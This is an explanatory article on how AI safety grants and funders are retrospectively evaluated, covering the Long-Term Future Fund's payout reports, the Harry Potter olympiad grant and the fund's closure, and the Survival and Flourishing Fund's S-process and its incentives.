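# Public retrospective reviews of AI safety grants and organizations

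## How AI safety work is funded and why its results are hard to judge

People who work on AI safety try to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing a catastrophe, including human extinction. Some of them study how to make AI systems do what their makers intend. Others work on laws and standards, or train newcomers to the field. The companies that build AI pay for part of this work, and donors pay for much of the rest. *Announcing Trace*, which introduced a public database of grants, reports $2.8 billion of funding and more than 4,500 grants to over 1,800 recipients, going back to 2003. Some of those sums are rough estimates, because not every funder says what it gave.

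Since 2016, funders, donors and independent reviewers have looked back at some of these grants to assess their results. A retrospective review is a published judgment of what a grant or an organization achieved. Donors want to know who used the last round of money well before they give more. But reviewers of AI safety grants lack most of the tools that reviewers of other charities rely on.

### The main funders

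The Long-Term Future Fund pooled donations and made small grants, usually between $5,000 and $200,000, to individuals, independent researchers and new projects. According to EA Funds, the grantmaking body that housed it, the fund made more than 820 grants totaling just under $35 million between 2017 and August 2026, when its managers stepped back and closed it.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund started in 2019 with about $2 million that came originally from Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who helped build Skype. Tallinn has supplied most of its money since. The fund organizes the judging of applications using a method called the S-process, in which software combines several judges' valuations. It announced that its main round for 2026 came to $63.64 million, with Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz as a second funder.

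Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is by far the largest of the three. It began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). Coefficient Giving (2025) reports that it has helped Moskovitz and Tuna give away more than $4 billion across all causes and has funded AI safety work since 2015.

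The three funders differ greatly in scale. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest from mid-2026, puts Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants in 2025 at about $400 million across 226 grants, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's at $35 million across 89. Those are averages of roughly $1.8 million and $390,000 per grant. The Long-Term Future Fund's lifetime average was a little over $40,000, enough to pay one person for some months. If that person's idea goes nowhere, they may leave nothing for a reviewer to find. Large grants can be hard to trace because they may be missing from public records. A later edition of the digest, on the grants platform Manifund, notes that Coefficient Giving's public database omits a $160 million grant announced in July 2026 and a grant of more than $70 million to the research group Redwood Research.

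### What a reviewer can count

Ordinary charity evaluation works best for programs like bed net distribution. The Against Malaria Foundation buys insecticide-treated nets and publishes running totals on its website. The totals shown above an October news item, *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026), were about 474 million nets funded and 853 million people protected. Randomized trials have measured how much such nets reduce child deaths, so an evaluator can estimate how many nets a donation buys and how many lives they save. GiveWell specializes in this kind of analysis, and Coefficient Giving's Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, called its recommendations the "gold standard" for global health giving.

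Progress on other causes has to be measured indirectly. Lead poisoning takes time to show up in national statistics, so Coefficient Giving often judges its lead grants by an intermediate measure, such as the amount of lead in spices. Researchers can still check whether that measure is meaningful by testing people's blood. In Bangladesh, the food safety authority acted after a 2019 study found high levels of lead in turmeric, and a follow-up study found that lead in people's blood had fallen by roughly 30%.

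AI safety has no direct measure of success comparable to a blood test, because the result that matters is a catastrophe that does not happen, and nobody can count those. Suppose that ten years of work cut the chance of a catastrophe from 10% to 9%. Out of a hundred possible worlds, ninety would have avoided catastrophe anyway, nine would suffer one despite the work, and one would avoid it because of the work. People in that one world could not tell it from the ninety. A catastrophe would not prove that the money was wasted either, since the odds might have been worse without the work.

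Coefficient Giving finds formal cost-effectiveness analysis of single grants less useful when the ultimate goal is too hard to measure. Its example is reducing the risk of a global catastrophe from bioterrorism. In such cases it ranks grants by intermediate goals and qualitative comparison. It also observes that philanthropy has poor feedback loops. A funder with bad judgment can carry on for as long as its donors keep paying, whereas a company that never makes a profit eventually closes.

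So reviewers count legible outputs, meaning results that an outsider can find and assess, such as papers, videos and working organizations. Papers are the easiest to count, but counting them favors people who publish. A researcher who spends a year advising a government in private will seem to have produced nothing.

Career outcomes matter a great deal for small grants. *A Qualitative Case for LTFF*, a defense of the Long-Term Future Fund, estimates that $1 million buys about ten person-years of work, split between independent research and helping people change careers. Part of that money goes to upskilling grants, which pay people to spend some months learning the skills that AI safety work needs. A reviewer can check a year later whether a recipient has a job in the field, but it takes much longer to find out whether they do anything useful in that job.

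Reviewers also look at whether an organization has survived. A nonprofit survives when funders renew its grants, so a reviewer who counts survival as success is partly counting the funders' opinion a second time. The funders' opinions are also not fully independent of one another, so grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Long-Term Future Fund and Open Philanthropy amount to less than three separate endorsements. Tallinn gave the Long-Term Future Fund about $2.1 million through two Survival and Flourishing Fund rounds in 2021. The chair of the Long-Term Future Fund was for a time also on Open Philanthropy's staff, an overlap that EA Funds later set out to reduce.

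Influence is probably closest to what donors want, but it is the hardest to establish. If a government adopts a rule that a grantee argued for, other groups may have argued for it too, so it is difficult to tell whether the grantee made a difference.

### What would have happened anyway

A grant's counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the grant. This impact can be far smaller than the achievement itself, and it is hard to judge because reviewers can observe only what happened.

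The case for a grant making a large difference is strongest when the grant is small and early. EA Funds argues that a first $25,000 often determines whether a pilot project runs at all, because many big institutions do not bother with sums of that size. It adds that applicants who cannot get money in time may take a safer path, such as a PhD or a secure job. But an applicant who does a PhD instead may write much the same paper two years later. In that case, the grant made the paper available two years sooner, which might be worth a lot or very little depending on how fast the field is moving.

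A grant's effect also depends on what other funders would have done without it. Karnofsky (2016) warned in *Hits-based giving* about grants that would suit another funder just as well. Either the other funder was about to pay, and the grant only sped things up a little, or the other funder had already said no, perhaps for good reasons. Karnofsky was then running Open Philanthropy, which had to worry about this less than most funders because of its size.

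In practice, the evidence is often just what grantees say they would have done without the money. They may not know, and they have some reason to give a flattering answer, particularly if they plan to apply again.

### Why a high failure rate proves little

Karnofsky's essay is better known for its main argument, which gave hits-based giving its name. This approach means funding many risky projects in the expectation that a few large successes will justify the rest. Karnofsky compared a $1 million grant certain to prevent 500 early deaths with another that has a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. Both prevent 500 deaths in expectation, so a funder who cares only about expected results should be indifferent between them. Open Philanthropy was willing to back projects that were more than 90% likely to fail. Karnofsky's model was the Rockefeller Foundation's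 support for farm research, which many people credit with starting the Green Revolution and which could have justified a very long list of failed grants. The approach was still in use ten years later, when EA Funds told donors to its new AI fund to expect that most grants would return little or nothing and that "the occasional home run" would make up for them.

This makes a funder's record hard to interpret. Suppose three hypothetical funds each make ten grants of $50,000. If one unit of value is what $50,000 would have achieved in the donors' next-best option, each fund has to produce 10 units to justify its existence.

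| | Fund A | Fund B | Fund C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants that achieved nothing | 7 | 7 | 1 |
| Modest successes | 2, worth 1 each | 2, worth 1 each | 9, worth 1.2 each |
| Best grant | 1, worth 30 | 1, worth 3 | none stands out |
| Total value | 32 | 5 | 10.8 |

How well each of these funds did depends almost entirely on how much its best grant achieved. Funds A and B both had a 70% failure rate, but Fund A did more than three times as well as its donors could have done elsewhere, while Fund B did half as well. Fund C had only one failure and barely beat the alternative. A reviewer who reported only how many grants failed would rank C first and could not tell A from B.

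It also depends on whether the fund caused that success. If there was a 90% chance that somebody else would have paid for Fund A's successful project, the grant's expected counterfactual impact drops from 30 units to 3, and Fund A's total falls to 5, the same as Fund B's. This leaves out whatever the other funder did with the money it saved. Anyone reviewing a hits-based funder should therefore spend most of their effort on its few biggest successes, and much of that effort on who else was ready to fund them.

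Fund B's managers might answer that they chose well and were unlucky, and they might be right. If every grant has a 10% chance of becoming a hit, a fund that makes ten grants will have no hits about 35% of the time. But bad luck becomes a less plausible explanation as the number of grants grows. After fifty grants, the chance of having no hits is about half a percent. The Long-Term Future Fund made more than 820 grants, so even if each had only a 1% chance of becoming a hit, there should be about eight hits. These figures assume that grants succeed or fail independently of each other. Fifty grants that rest on the same mistaken theory do not, but the managers would still be responsible for choosing that theory.

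"We accept failure" also doesn't cover grants that do harm, by drawing good people away from better work or spreading a bad idea. The table leaves out this harm because it treats zero as the worst possible result. In May 2026 the safety researcher Dan Braun praised colleagues whose ambitious research had not succeeded, including work that many people could see at the time would fail. In the replies to *Dan Braun's Shortform* (2026), another researcher, Buck Shlegeris, wished that Braun had praised only bets that were worth making beforehand, such as the Alignment Research Center's theoretical work. Shlegeris thought mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what happens inside a neural network, was "probably pretty bad for the AI safety field overall" because of what its researchers could have been doing instead. Many people in the field would disagree, but if Shlegeris is right,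 a reviewer who counts papers and careers would rate work that harmed the field as a success.

Judging a grant by what was known when it was made requires some record of the funder's reasons. Published reasons help, though perhaps less than one would hope. At Open Philanthropy in 2016, staff argued for grants in internal documents, which other staff later adapted for publication. Karnofsky wanted the internal case and the public write-up kept separate so that nobody would avoid a good grant because it was hard to explain, and he did not expect the published version to persuade every reader.

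### Four questions

Reviewers who say that a grant "worked" can mean quite different things by it. They may be answering any of four questions:

1. Was the work done?
2. Was it good?
3. Did the grant cause it?
4. Did it reduce risk?

A fund might pay a physicist $50,000 to spend six months moving into AI safety and writing one research paper. Anyone can check online whether the paper exists. Judging its quality requires a reader who knows the subject, and two such readers may disagree. A reviewer deciding whether the grant caused the paper has to guess at the physicist's savings, other offers and determination to do the work anyway. Deciding whether the paper reduced risk also requires a view about which dangers are real, and some reason to think that someone who controls an AI system will act differently because of the paper.

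Finishing a funded project does not show that the grant made a difference. A fund could truthfully report that 90% of its grantees finished what they promised, even if its grants had changed nothing. A physicist funded to write a paper might also drop it after two months to start an organization that turns out to matter, and a reviewer who checked only for the paper would record a failure.

### The published records

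The records on these questions go back to 2016 and come in several kinds. In payout reports, a fund publicly lists the grants it made in a period and gives reasons for some or all of them. The Long-Term Future Fund made grants from 2017 to 2026, but by mid-2026 it had not posted a payout report "in a long time", according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's table of recommendations runs from the third quarter of 2019 to 2026 and usually lists a grant's purpose as "general support". Yearly comparisons of organizations' publications with their spending cover 2016 to 2021, and donor guides and surveys of research have partly replaced them since. The other kinds, which have appeared irregularly over the same decade, are checks on what individual grants produced, surveys of people who went through funded training programs, outside evaluations of the funds, and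 forecasts of grant results that someone later scored.

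## Reasons published when grants are made: the Long-Term Future Fund's payout reports

The Long-Term Future Fund's more detailed payout reports explain why a fund manager wanted to make a grant and what worried them about it. Managers wrote most of these explanations before anyone knew how the projects would turn out, so readers can later compare the managers' expectations with the results.

Nick Beckstead, who ran the fund alone until 2018, published only brief notes, but the team that took over wrote far more. The Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019) report covers 21 grants worth $875,150, and in most cases the manager who was most excited about a grant wrote it up. The Long-Term Future Fund's *August 2019* (2019) report followed the same practice. Readers therefore usually get the strongest supporter's case for a grant and learn little about what the other managers thought.

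Some managers explained their grants in much more detail than others. Matt Wage wrote two sentences about a $40,000 grant for Shahar Avin's role-playing exercises on AI strategy. Alex Zhu recommended $30,000 each for three independent researchers and gave almost the same reason each time, which was that the researcher had promising ideas and had taught Zhu a lot about AI safety in conversation. Zhu added that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest AI safety organizations, would assess the quality of the work, but didn't say when or by what standard.

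Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, wrote the longest explanations, which included many doubts. The largest grant in the report was $150,000 to the Center for Applied Rationality, which ran workshops on clear thinking. Habryka credited the center with a great deal of past impact but explained why this might not continue. All of its founding staff had left, and the remaining staff seemed bored by the introductory workshops that Habryka valued most. The grant went ahead largely because the center had skipped its usual fundraiser and might otherwise have had to lay people off. Habryka also disclosed technically being an employee of the center.

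Habryka introduced the report on the final round of 2019, 15 grants worth $471,000, by explaining that the team had not had time for the usual detail. The fund kept publishing detailed reports, the last of which covered grants through 2021, but by then it was growing very fast. Asya Bergal, who became its chair in February 2021, reports in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (2023) that the fund received 211 applications in 2020 and made 34 grants, worth about $1.3 million. In the year to March 2023 it received 878 applications and made 263 grants, worth about $9.1 million. Bergal stopped requiring payout reports and relied on a public database of grants instead, hoping that managers would publish their reasoning voluntarily. They mostly didn't, and Bergal later thought this should have been obvious.

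### The Harry Potter grant

One of the April 2019 write-ups drew especially heavy criticism. Mikhail Yagudin had asked for $28,000 to give printed copies of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* to medalists at the 2019 European Girls' Mathematical Olympiad in Kyiv and the 2020 International Mathematical Olympiad in Saint Petersburg. The book is a fan novel by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the AI safety field, and is about 2,000 pages long in print. About 650 people would receive it, at roughly $43 each.

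Habryka divided the case for the grant into three questions: how the novel affects its readers, whether olympiad medalists would be good recipients, and whether Yagudin's team could carry out the plan.

Habryka's main evidence for the novel was that many leading people in the community had joined after reading it, including some of the fund's grantees and managers. Habryka also thought it taught scientific thinking unusually well. Its characters form hypotheses and drop them when they fail, real research findings drive the plot, and a careful reader can work out the answers before the end. Olympiads select strongly for intelligence, and the medalists are young enough that they have not yet chosen a university. Habryka admitted that the team was the weakest part of the argument. Habryka didn't know Yagudin and had no strong endorsement to go on, but Yagudin was working with people who had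 run similar projects well, and the possible harm looked small.

The evidence about leading people has a selection effect, because Habryka was looking at readers who had gone on to join the community. Hundreds of thousands of people have read the novel, and most of them presumably never worked on AI safety or similar problems. The grant's value depended on the share of the 650 medalists who would change their plans, and Habryka gave no estimate of it. Even a tiny share could have justified the money. If one recipient in 200 took up AI safety because of the book, the grant would have recruited about three people at around $9,000 each, compared with the $30,000 the fund was paying for a typical independent researcher. If the share were one in 5,000, the grant would most likely have recruited no one.

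The grant's main critic in the comments argued that it fell short of the standards of effective altruism, the movement behind the fund, which tries to use evidence to find the best ways of doing good. The critic said that books about effective altruism would be a cheaper way to interest medalists in it, and that a link to a talk by the philosopher Peter Singer would be free. If the aim was to teach reasoning, the critic argued, olympiad winners seemed to need it less than almost anyone. The critic also thought the write-up would put newcomers off the whole movement. Other commenters worried that medalists who disliked the novel would think worse of the ideas associated with it.

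Habryka replied that grantmakers should fund whatever they think will work best, even when their evidence is hard to convey to strangers, and then explain as much of it as they can. The managers had warned donors on the fund's website that it favored newer projects, so donors could have chosen not to give to it. On reputation, Habryka pointed out that the books would not carry effective altruism branding, that the organizers had read the novel and liked it, and that many olympiad participants already knew it. This last point also weakens the case for the grant, because some medalists would have read the book anyway. Yagudin added that the organizers would probably not have accepted the critic's alternatives as prizes.

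Several defenders of the grant said they wanted to help the medalists think better, not to recruit them. One would have been content with a medalist who thought about effective altruism and became a critic of it. This may be a decent attitude toward teenagers, but it makes the grant hard to review because hardly any later career would count as a failure.

Habryka also told the critics that without the grant there would probably be no books. But a private donor paid for them before the Centre for Effective Altruism, which had to approve the fund's payments, had decided. The centre declined to fund another recommendation in the round, $20,000 for Lauren Lee to recover from burnout and start new projects, and a private donor who knew of the application funded it instead. Another commenter had counted 20 of the round's 23 recommendations, including these two, as opportunities that no other donor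 would have found or funded. The fund deserves some of the credit if the donors heard about the projects because of it, as they may have, but its money was not needed.

A reviewer could still check some of the write-up's claims by asking the medalists whether they received the books and read them. Because olympiads publish their results, the reviewer could also compare these medalists' careers with those of earlier medalists who got no book. An effect of three people in 650 would be hard to tell apart from chance, though, so the reviewer would have to ask anyone who ended up in AI safety how they got there. No such comparison seems to exist. *No one has the ball on 1500 Russian olympiad winners* concerns a separate, later giveaway of the same novel to more than twice as many prizewinners in mathematics and the sciences. The post's title is a complaint that nobody was following up, although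 the organizers had contact details for all the winners.

### Grants without public reports

The report after the one on late 2021 covered sixteen months. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023) gave most grants one line each and wrote at length about only some. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues covered the next eleven months and highlighted seven grants. In both periods, some grantees asked the fund to publish nothing about them, and in the second, others asked it to omit their names. The table gives the totals, with percentages calculated from the number of grants and the money paid.

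| | January 2022 to April 2023 | May 2023 to March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Grants paid | 327 | 141 |
| Money paid | $12.16 million | $5.36 million |
| Applications accepted, counting desk rejections | 37.4% | 19.3% |
| Grantees with no public report | 52, worth $1.41 million | 13, worth $0.53 million |
| Share of grants with no public report | 16% | 9% |
| Share of money with no public report | 12% | 10% |
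| Grantees listed without a name | no figure given | 25, worth $0.79 million |

A desk rejection is one that a manager makes without a full evaluation. The acceptance rate roughly halved between the two periods, which reflects the fund's money more than the quality of the applicants. Funding for the whole field shrank at the end of 2022, after the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founders had been major donors, and the managers raised their standards in response. Bergal and colleagues estimated that under the new standard they would have turned down 28% of the grants they had made earlier in 2022, even though nobody had learned anything new about those projects. The fund's acceptance of a project is therefore a weak sign of its quality unless one also knows how much money the managers had at the time.

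The withheld grants were not unusually large. They averaged about $27,000 in the first period and $41,000 in the second, compared with $39,000 and $38,000 for the rest. The second report does not identify the grantees for 38 of 141 grants, counting both the withheld grants and those without names, and these 38 account for about a quarter of the money.

Public reporting became optional because Bergal wanted the change. Bergal believed it brought in better applications, presumably from people who would not have applied if public reporting had been required, and still supported it when leaving the fund. Bergal thought the fund could do good by sharing its reasoning or by making more good grants, but that time spent on one left less for the other, and cared more about the grants. Some donors were disappointed, and Bergal accepted that there was room for disagreement.

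Linchuan Zhang, the main author of the second report, had become less sure about letting grantees remain anonymous. The option was meant for people with sensitive personal circumstances and for research that could be dangerous to publicize. Zhang suspected that some grantees just found it a nuisance to have their funding made public, which was understandable in each case but made it harder for everyone to learn. Another manager disagreed. Donors can do little with an anonymous entry. For example, one of the seven highlighted grants paid $17,000 toward a study of security weaknesses in new biotechnology. Zhang thought it might have been the fund's best biosecurity grant of the year, or at least among the top three, but the report names neither the grantee nor the two outside advisers on whom Zhang had relied heavily.

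### What went wrong as the fund grew

Bergal's reflections are mostly about how the fund treated its applicants. The median applicant between January 2022 and April 2023 waited 29 days for an answer. The average wait across the fund's history was 54 days, because a few people waited far longer. The fund also could not reliably answer applicants by their deadlines. Bergal accepted a fair share of the blame for these problems.

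The fund relied on managers with other jobs, who worked on it three to ten hours a week and had no one supervising them. EA Funds, the parent body, had one full-time employee. Bergal had replaced three application rounds a year with a form that was always open, and thought this had greatly increased the fund's impact by bringing in projects that other funders never saw. But the change also gave the busy managers deadlines all year. After FTX collapsed, more people applied, each decision mattered more, and at least one manager was too busy with the aftermath to do much else. Hiring was difficult because suitable people preferred to do their own work, and Bergal was not convinced they were wrong to prefer it. Hiring weaker candidates had not helped, because Bergal then had to check their work.

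By 2023, a single manager evaluated most applications, and a second person, usually Bergal, looked over the result. Bergal described a shift from a "lively epistemic forum" to a "solitary grantmaking machine".

A rough calculation suggests that by mid-2023 the fund's managers had little time for each application. There were nine managers, counting guests, and about 90 applications a month. If each manager worked the hours that Bergal describes, and they rejected a quarter of the applications at a glance, they had a combined total of roughly two to six hours for each of the rest. In 2019 Habryka had told commenters that judging a stranger with an ambitious plan took at least five extra hours, and often ten. Habryka expected the average grant made without that work to do more harm than good.

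The fund may have coped by backing people its managers already knew something about. A former manager who replied to Bergal said that managers short of time relied on their own networks, so they found it easy to fund people from the effective altruism community and often missed good candidates outside it. According to the former manager, they also avoided new organizations with large budgets, which take a long time to assess, or relied on Open Philanthropy's opinion of them. This manager had left for other reasons but decided not to return, partly because of doubts about moving money within existing social circles with so little supervision.

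Bergal saw no particular reason to think that the quality of the grants had declined, and guessed that the fund had done a lot of good overall. The grantees Bergal singled out included Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, the prediction site Manifold Markets, and SERI MATS, which pairs new researchers with mentors. This assessment is an insider's opinion, since Bergal was then the main check on most of the fund's decisions. The reflections don't measure grant quality, so they cannot show whether the 2022 grants were better or worse than those of 2019.

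### Reasons but few predictions

Publishing reasons when a grant is made guards against hindsight, because a manager cannot easily rewrite them once the project has succeeded or failed. The best example in these reports is the $200,000 that paid three engineers to build Manifold Markets, where people bet play money on future events. Zhang's notes from March 2022 give two reasons for the grant: it would get three strong engineers to work on the community's problems, and they made a good team. Zhang explicitly did not rely on any theory about why play-money betting would be useful. A later note described the team as perhaps the strongest of its kind in the community. In June 2023 Zhang added that the grant's value had become harder to judge, because money was now scarce, but praised the site for training people to think better. That benefit had played no part in the original decision, and only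 the dated notes show that the justification changed.

Readers can trace Habryka's opinion of Alexander Turner in the same way. In April 2019 Turner received $30,000 to work on limiting an AI system's side effects. Habryka thought this line of work very unlikely to make much progress on the central problems, but admired how Turner approached it and trusted other researchers who were more hopeful. By 2023 the fund had made three more grants to Turner and one to a team he led, and had approved a further $220,000. Habryka was still not excited about the research directions, but called these grants probably among the best the fund had made in recent years, because Turner had found more of interest than expected in an approach Habryka had largely dismissed. This assessment carries some weight because Habryka changed their mind in public, in a way that made their earlier judgment look worse. But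 Habryka had also recommended the grants, and had no space to explain which results had been persuasive.

Most of these write-ups lack a prediction that someone could score. Some applicants came close to supplying one. Kyle Fish, who asked for $30,000 in late 2019 to survey technical projects in biosecurity, suggested counting how many people changed careers because of the survey, how many projects it started and how much funding it attracted. Neither Fish nor the fund said what results would be good enough, so if two people had changed careers, a reviewer couldn't tell whether the grant was a disappointment.

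A grant with a definite goal is easier to check. The fund gave $40,000 to Lisa Thiergart and Monte MacDiarmid to turn finished research on steering language models into conference publications. Zhang and colleagues reported that the grant had led to two preprints, but as far as they knew, neither had yet appeared at a conference or in a journal. Joshua Clymer got $1,500 for computing time and published the promised paper, which found that models trained to follow instructions on easy tasks do not reliably do so on hard ones. Both entries show whether the work was done, but a donor would want to know more than that.

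Whether the work was good can be much less clear, even to its funders. Logan Smith, whom the fund had supported at $40,000 every six months, worked on a team that used sparse autoencoders to find interpretable patterns inside language models. Zhang thought this work and similar research at the AI company Anthropic were among the year's most meaningful advances in AI safety. A senior researcher who read a draft objected strongly that Anthropic's work was far more valuable, because it alone gave others enough reason to build on the method. Zhang published the objection and admitted lacking the expertise to settle it.

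The seven highlighted grants are also a poor guide to the other 134. Zhang chose them because they were interesting and covered a wide range of the fund's activities, and none is a clear failure. The least flattering detail is that Miles, who received $121,575, had gone about a year without a new video before releasing a long one. Estimating the fund's failure rate would require reviewing a random sample of the grants, or all of them.

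When a commenter asked in 2019 how the fund would follow up its grants, Habryka answered that the managers had little time for it and would mostly look at past results when people applied again. This saves effort and gives the manager a strong reason to look closely, but the fund learns more about people who stay in the field and reapply than about those who give up. The approach worked more or less as planned with Tegan McCaslin. The fund granted McCaslin $30,000 in April 2019 for research on AI forecasting, and Habryka promised to read the work much more carefully before paying for more of it. The fund renewed the grant later that year at $40,000, and Habryka cited two early drafts and testimonials from other researchers. Later checks on the fund's grants had to start from records like these.

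### The closure and the new fund

In August 2026, Caleb Parikh, who by then led the fund, explained why its managers were closing it. They had other work that seemed more valuable. The fund had always depended on people who spent most of their time doing the kind of work it paid for, and Parikh did not think full-time grantmakers would develop the same depth of judgment. Some of the grants that most excited Parikh, which went to individuals, companies or work close to politics, also caused disproportionate legal trouble for the Centre for Effective Altruism, and over time Parikh had begun to avoid considering such grants. Other funders had also entered the field since 2017, so small projects had more places to apply.

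Parikh argued against EA Funds giving the fund's name to a new team, because the fund's track record mostly reflected the judgment of particular people. A new team using the old name would start with a reputation, good or bad, that it had not earned. The managers reasoned the same way about the remaining money, since donors had trusted them in particular to spend it. They decided to grant up to three-quarters of it themselves, mostly through a new joint funding scheme called Lightcone Commons, and to use the rest to start the fund's successor.

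If Parikh is right, it makes little sense to ask how good the Long-Term Future Fund was between 2017 and 2026, because several different groups of people ran it during that time. Of the four managers who wrote the April 2019 report, only Habryka was still a permanent manager in mid-2023. A donor would do better to ask how well Habryka's or Zhang's choices turned out, which the signed write-ups make possible for a minority of grants. A table entry with only a name, a sum and a purpose does not show who chose the grant. The short format saved the managers a lot of time, but it made the record less useful for deciding which of them to trust with money again.

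The successor, the Transformative AI Fund, launched on 11 August 2026, the day of the closure, according to the EA Forum's *Transformative AI Fund* (2026) page. It has a full-time team led by Lowe Lundin and about $1 million in starting funds. Its grants typically range from $10,000 to $150,000, according to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* page. Lundin's team has promised to be open by default. It will leave a grant out of the public database when it agrees with the grantee that the work needs privacy, but will still count the grant in published totals. This is stricter than the old policy, under which a grantee only had to ask to be left out.

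The team also promised quarterly reports with a breakdown of spending, an assessment of impact and sample write-ups explaining why it made particular grants. EA Funds asked donors to judge the fund by these reports rather than by its launch announcement. The first is due before the end of 2026, and searches in early December had not yet found it. Giving What We Can, which advises donors on where to give, lists the new fund on its *Effective Altruism Funds* page as one it supports but has not yet evaluated.

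## Grant tables produced by several judges: the Survival and Flourishing Fund

Unlike the Long-Term Future Fund, which has published long write-ups, the Survival and Flourishing Fund publishes tables that give no reasons. They show how much its judges wanted each organization to receive, usually to the nearest thousand dollars. The fund has announced grants every year since 2019, but the tables are hard to read as a running record of what well-informed people thought of each organization, because the S-process does not average the judges' opinions and much besides opinion changes between rounds.

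### How a round works

Tallinn and any other funders begin by choosing four to twelve judges, whom the fund calls recommenders, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's page *S-Process for making grant recommendations*. The fullest description of their work is a long account by Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI and was a recommender in the second half of 2021. For that round, Tallinn listed suitable people, asked who was interested, and then chose partly at random and partly by rules of thumb, such as mixing new and returning recommenders. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* that the core of the process has stayed the same since then, apart from a new preliminary evaluation of applications.

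Most applicants reach the recommenders only after receiving a Speculation Grant. These quick grants are made throughout the year by "speculators", whom Tallinn or one of the fund's advisers has picked. The Survival and Flourishing Fund says over 95% of applications evaluated in past rounds had received one. A recommender can add an application that no speculator backed, but rarely does.

At the first meeting in 2021, the recommenders declared their conflicts of interest, and the group voted on each one. A recommender with a conflict could answer questions about the organization but otherwise stayed out of the discussion and could not give it money.

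Each recommender then entered a marginal value function for every applicant in the software by setting the value of the first dollar, the last useful dollar, and the shape of the curve between them. A recommender who thought an organization badly needed its first $50,000 and could do little with the rest would choose a curve that dropped steeply at the start. The list of applicants also included an imaginary organization called "hold", which stood for keeping the money for a later round.

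The recommenders met three times, with an optional extra meeting, and between meetings they read applications and talked to applicants. The software flagged applicants they disagreed about, and the recommenders voted on which ones to discuss. They could change their curves until the end of the last meeting.

The funders also entered curves, each showing the value of letting a particular recommender direct one more dollar. In 2021, the most trusted recommender directed about twice as much money as the least trusted, excluding the money they chose to hold.

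Finally, the software took turns on the recommenders' behalf. On each turn, it gave $1,000 of one recommender's money to whichever applicant ranked highest on that recommender's curves, given what the applicant had already received. The turns continued until the money ran out or holding it ranked above giving more. Funders can still adjust the amounts afterward and have the final say.

### A worked example

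Suppose three recommenders have $100,000 each and value each unspent dollar at 4. One of them values an applicant's first dollar at 9 and has no better option. For this recommender, the value of the next dollar falls in a straight line to zero at $180,000, so after the applicant has received *x* dollars, the next is worth 9 − *x*/20,000. The other two value the applicant at 0. The first recommender gives $1,000 at a time until the next dollar is worth only 4, at $100,000. A judge who held the average of the three views would value the first dollar at 3, less than an unspent dollar, and would give nothing.

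In the same example, all three recommenders moderately like a second applicant. Each recommender values the first dollar given to that applicant at 5, and the value falls at the same rate as before.

| | First applicant | Second applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the first dollar to each recommender | 9, 0 and 0 | 5, 5 and 5 |
| Average value of the first dollar | 3 | 5 |
| Grant under the S-process | $100,000 | $20,000 |
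| Grant from a judge with the average view | $0 | $20,000 |

The second applicant has more support on average but gets a fifth as much money. The fund intends this, and notes under its tables that the S-process favors projects that at least one recommender is excited about and that the results do not represent the group's average opinion. This suits hits-based giving, because a panel that had to agree would probably turn down most strange ideas, including the few that would have worked.

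The drawback is that the other two recommenders' evaluations cannot count against an applicant. If one of them thought the first applicant would do serious harm, the applicant would still get its $100,000 unless that recommender persuaded their colleague not to fund it. Mowshowitz suggested letting recommenders enter negative values, which everyone else could see.

### Mowshowitz's account of 2021

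The round that Mowshowitz described gave away $9.6 million. Much of the account describes what applicants should do to get more money, which often differed from what Mowshowitz wanted them to do.

Mowshowitz's first piece of advice, after applying at all, was to ask for a lot. In the example, the value of each additional dollar falls in a straight line from 9 to zero, and unspent money is worth 4, so a recommender stops at five-ninths of the amount an applicant could use. An applicant that could use $180,000 gets $100,000. If it persuades the recommender that it could use up to $360,000, it gets $200,000 (assuming the recommender has that much), even though its first dollar is worth no more than before. Recommenders could partly correct for this by changing the shape of the curve, but Mowshowitz thought they fell far short of correcting for it fully. An organization that received the extra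 money would then feel pressure to spend it and grow, because funders might take unspent money as a sign that it needed less.

A familiar story about how the work would do good also helped an applicant. An organization planning to write AI policy papers fit a category that recommenders already accepted, even when nobody could say what the papers would change. Supporters of a long shot with a large possible payoff had less to cite in its favor. So in practice the panel was more cautious than the S-process requires.

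People who knew the recommenders were more likely to hear about the fund and understand how to apply. They also had an advantage because the recommenders, who were short of time, relied on what they or their friends already thought of an applicant. The recommenders felt more comfortable with groups in the effective altruism movement, and most of the money went to organizations that openly identified with it, although the fund has no formal connection to it. Being too close to a recommender could also hurt an applicant. Mowshowitz had to stay out of the decision on Lightcone Infrastructure, the organization behind LessWrong, and believed that this cost it a decent amount of money.

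Mowshowitz called the underlying problem "too much money". Cryptocurrency had made several donors rich, and the panel had more money than it could give to good applicants. Any one recommender, given the whole sum, would have returned a substantial part of it, and the panel came close to spending it all only by combining everyone's lists. Applicants therefore had to be better than nothing rather than better than each other, and some received six- or seven-figure grants after very little investigation. A grant from this round shows that an organization met at least one recommender's fairly low standard.

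This is the view of Mowshowitz, one of six recommenders and an outspoken critic of effective altruism, who praised the others for acting honestly and not trying to game the software. Anyone can check the points about asking for more money, because they follow from how the curves work. The claims about insiders rest mostly on Mowshowitz's impressions of the discussions, and it would be hard to collect everyone's version because three of the six recommenders chose to remain anonymous.

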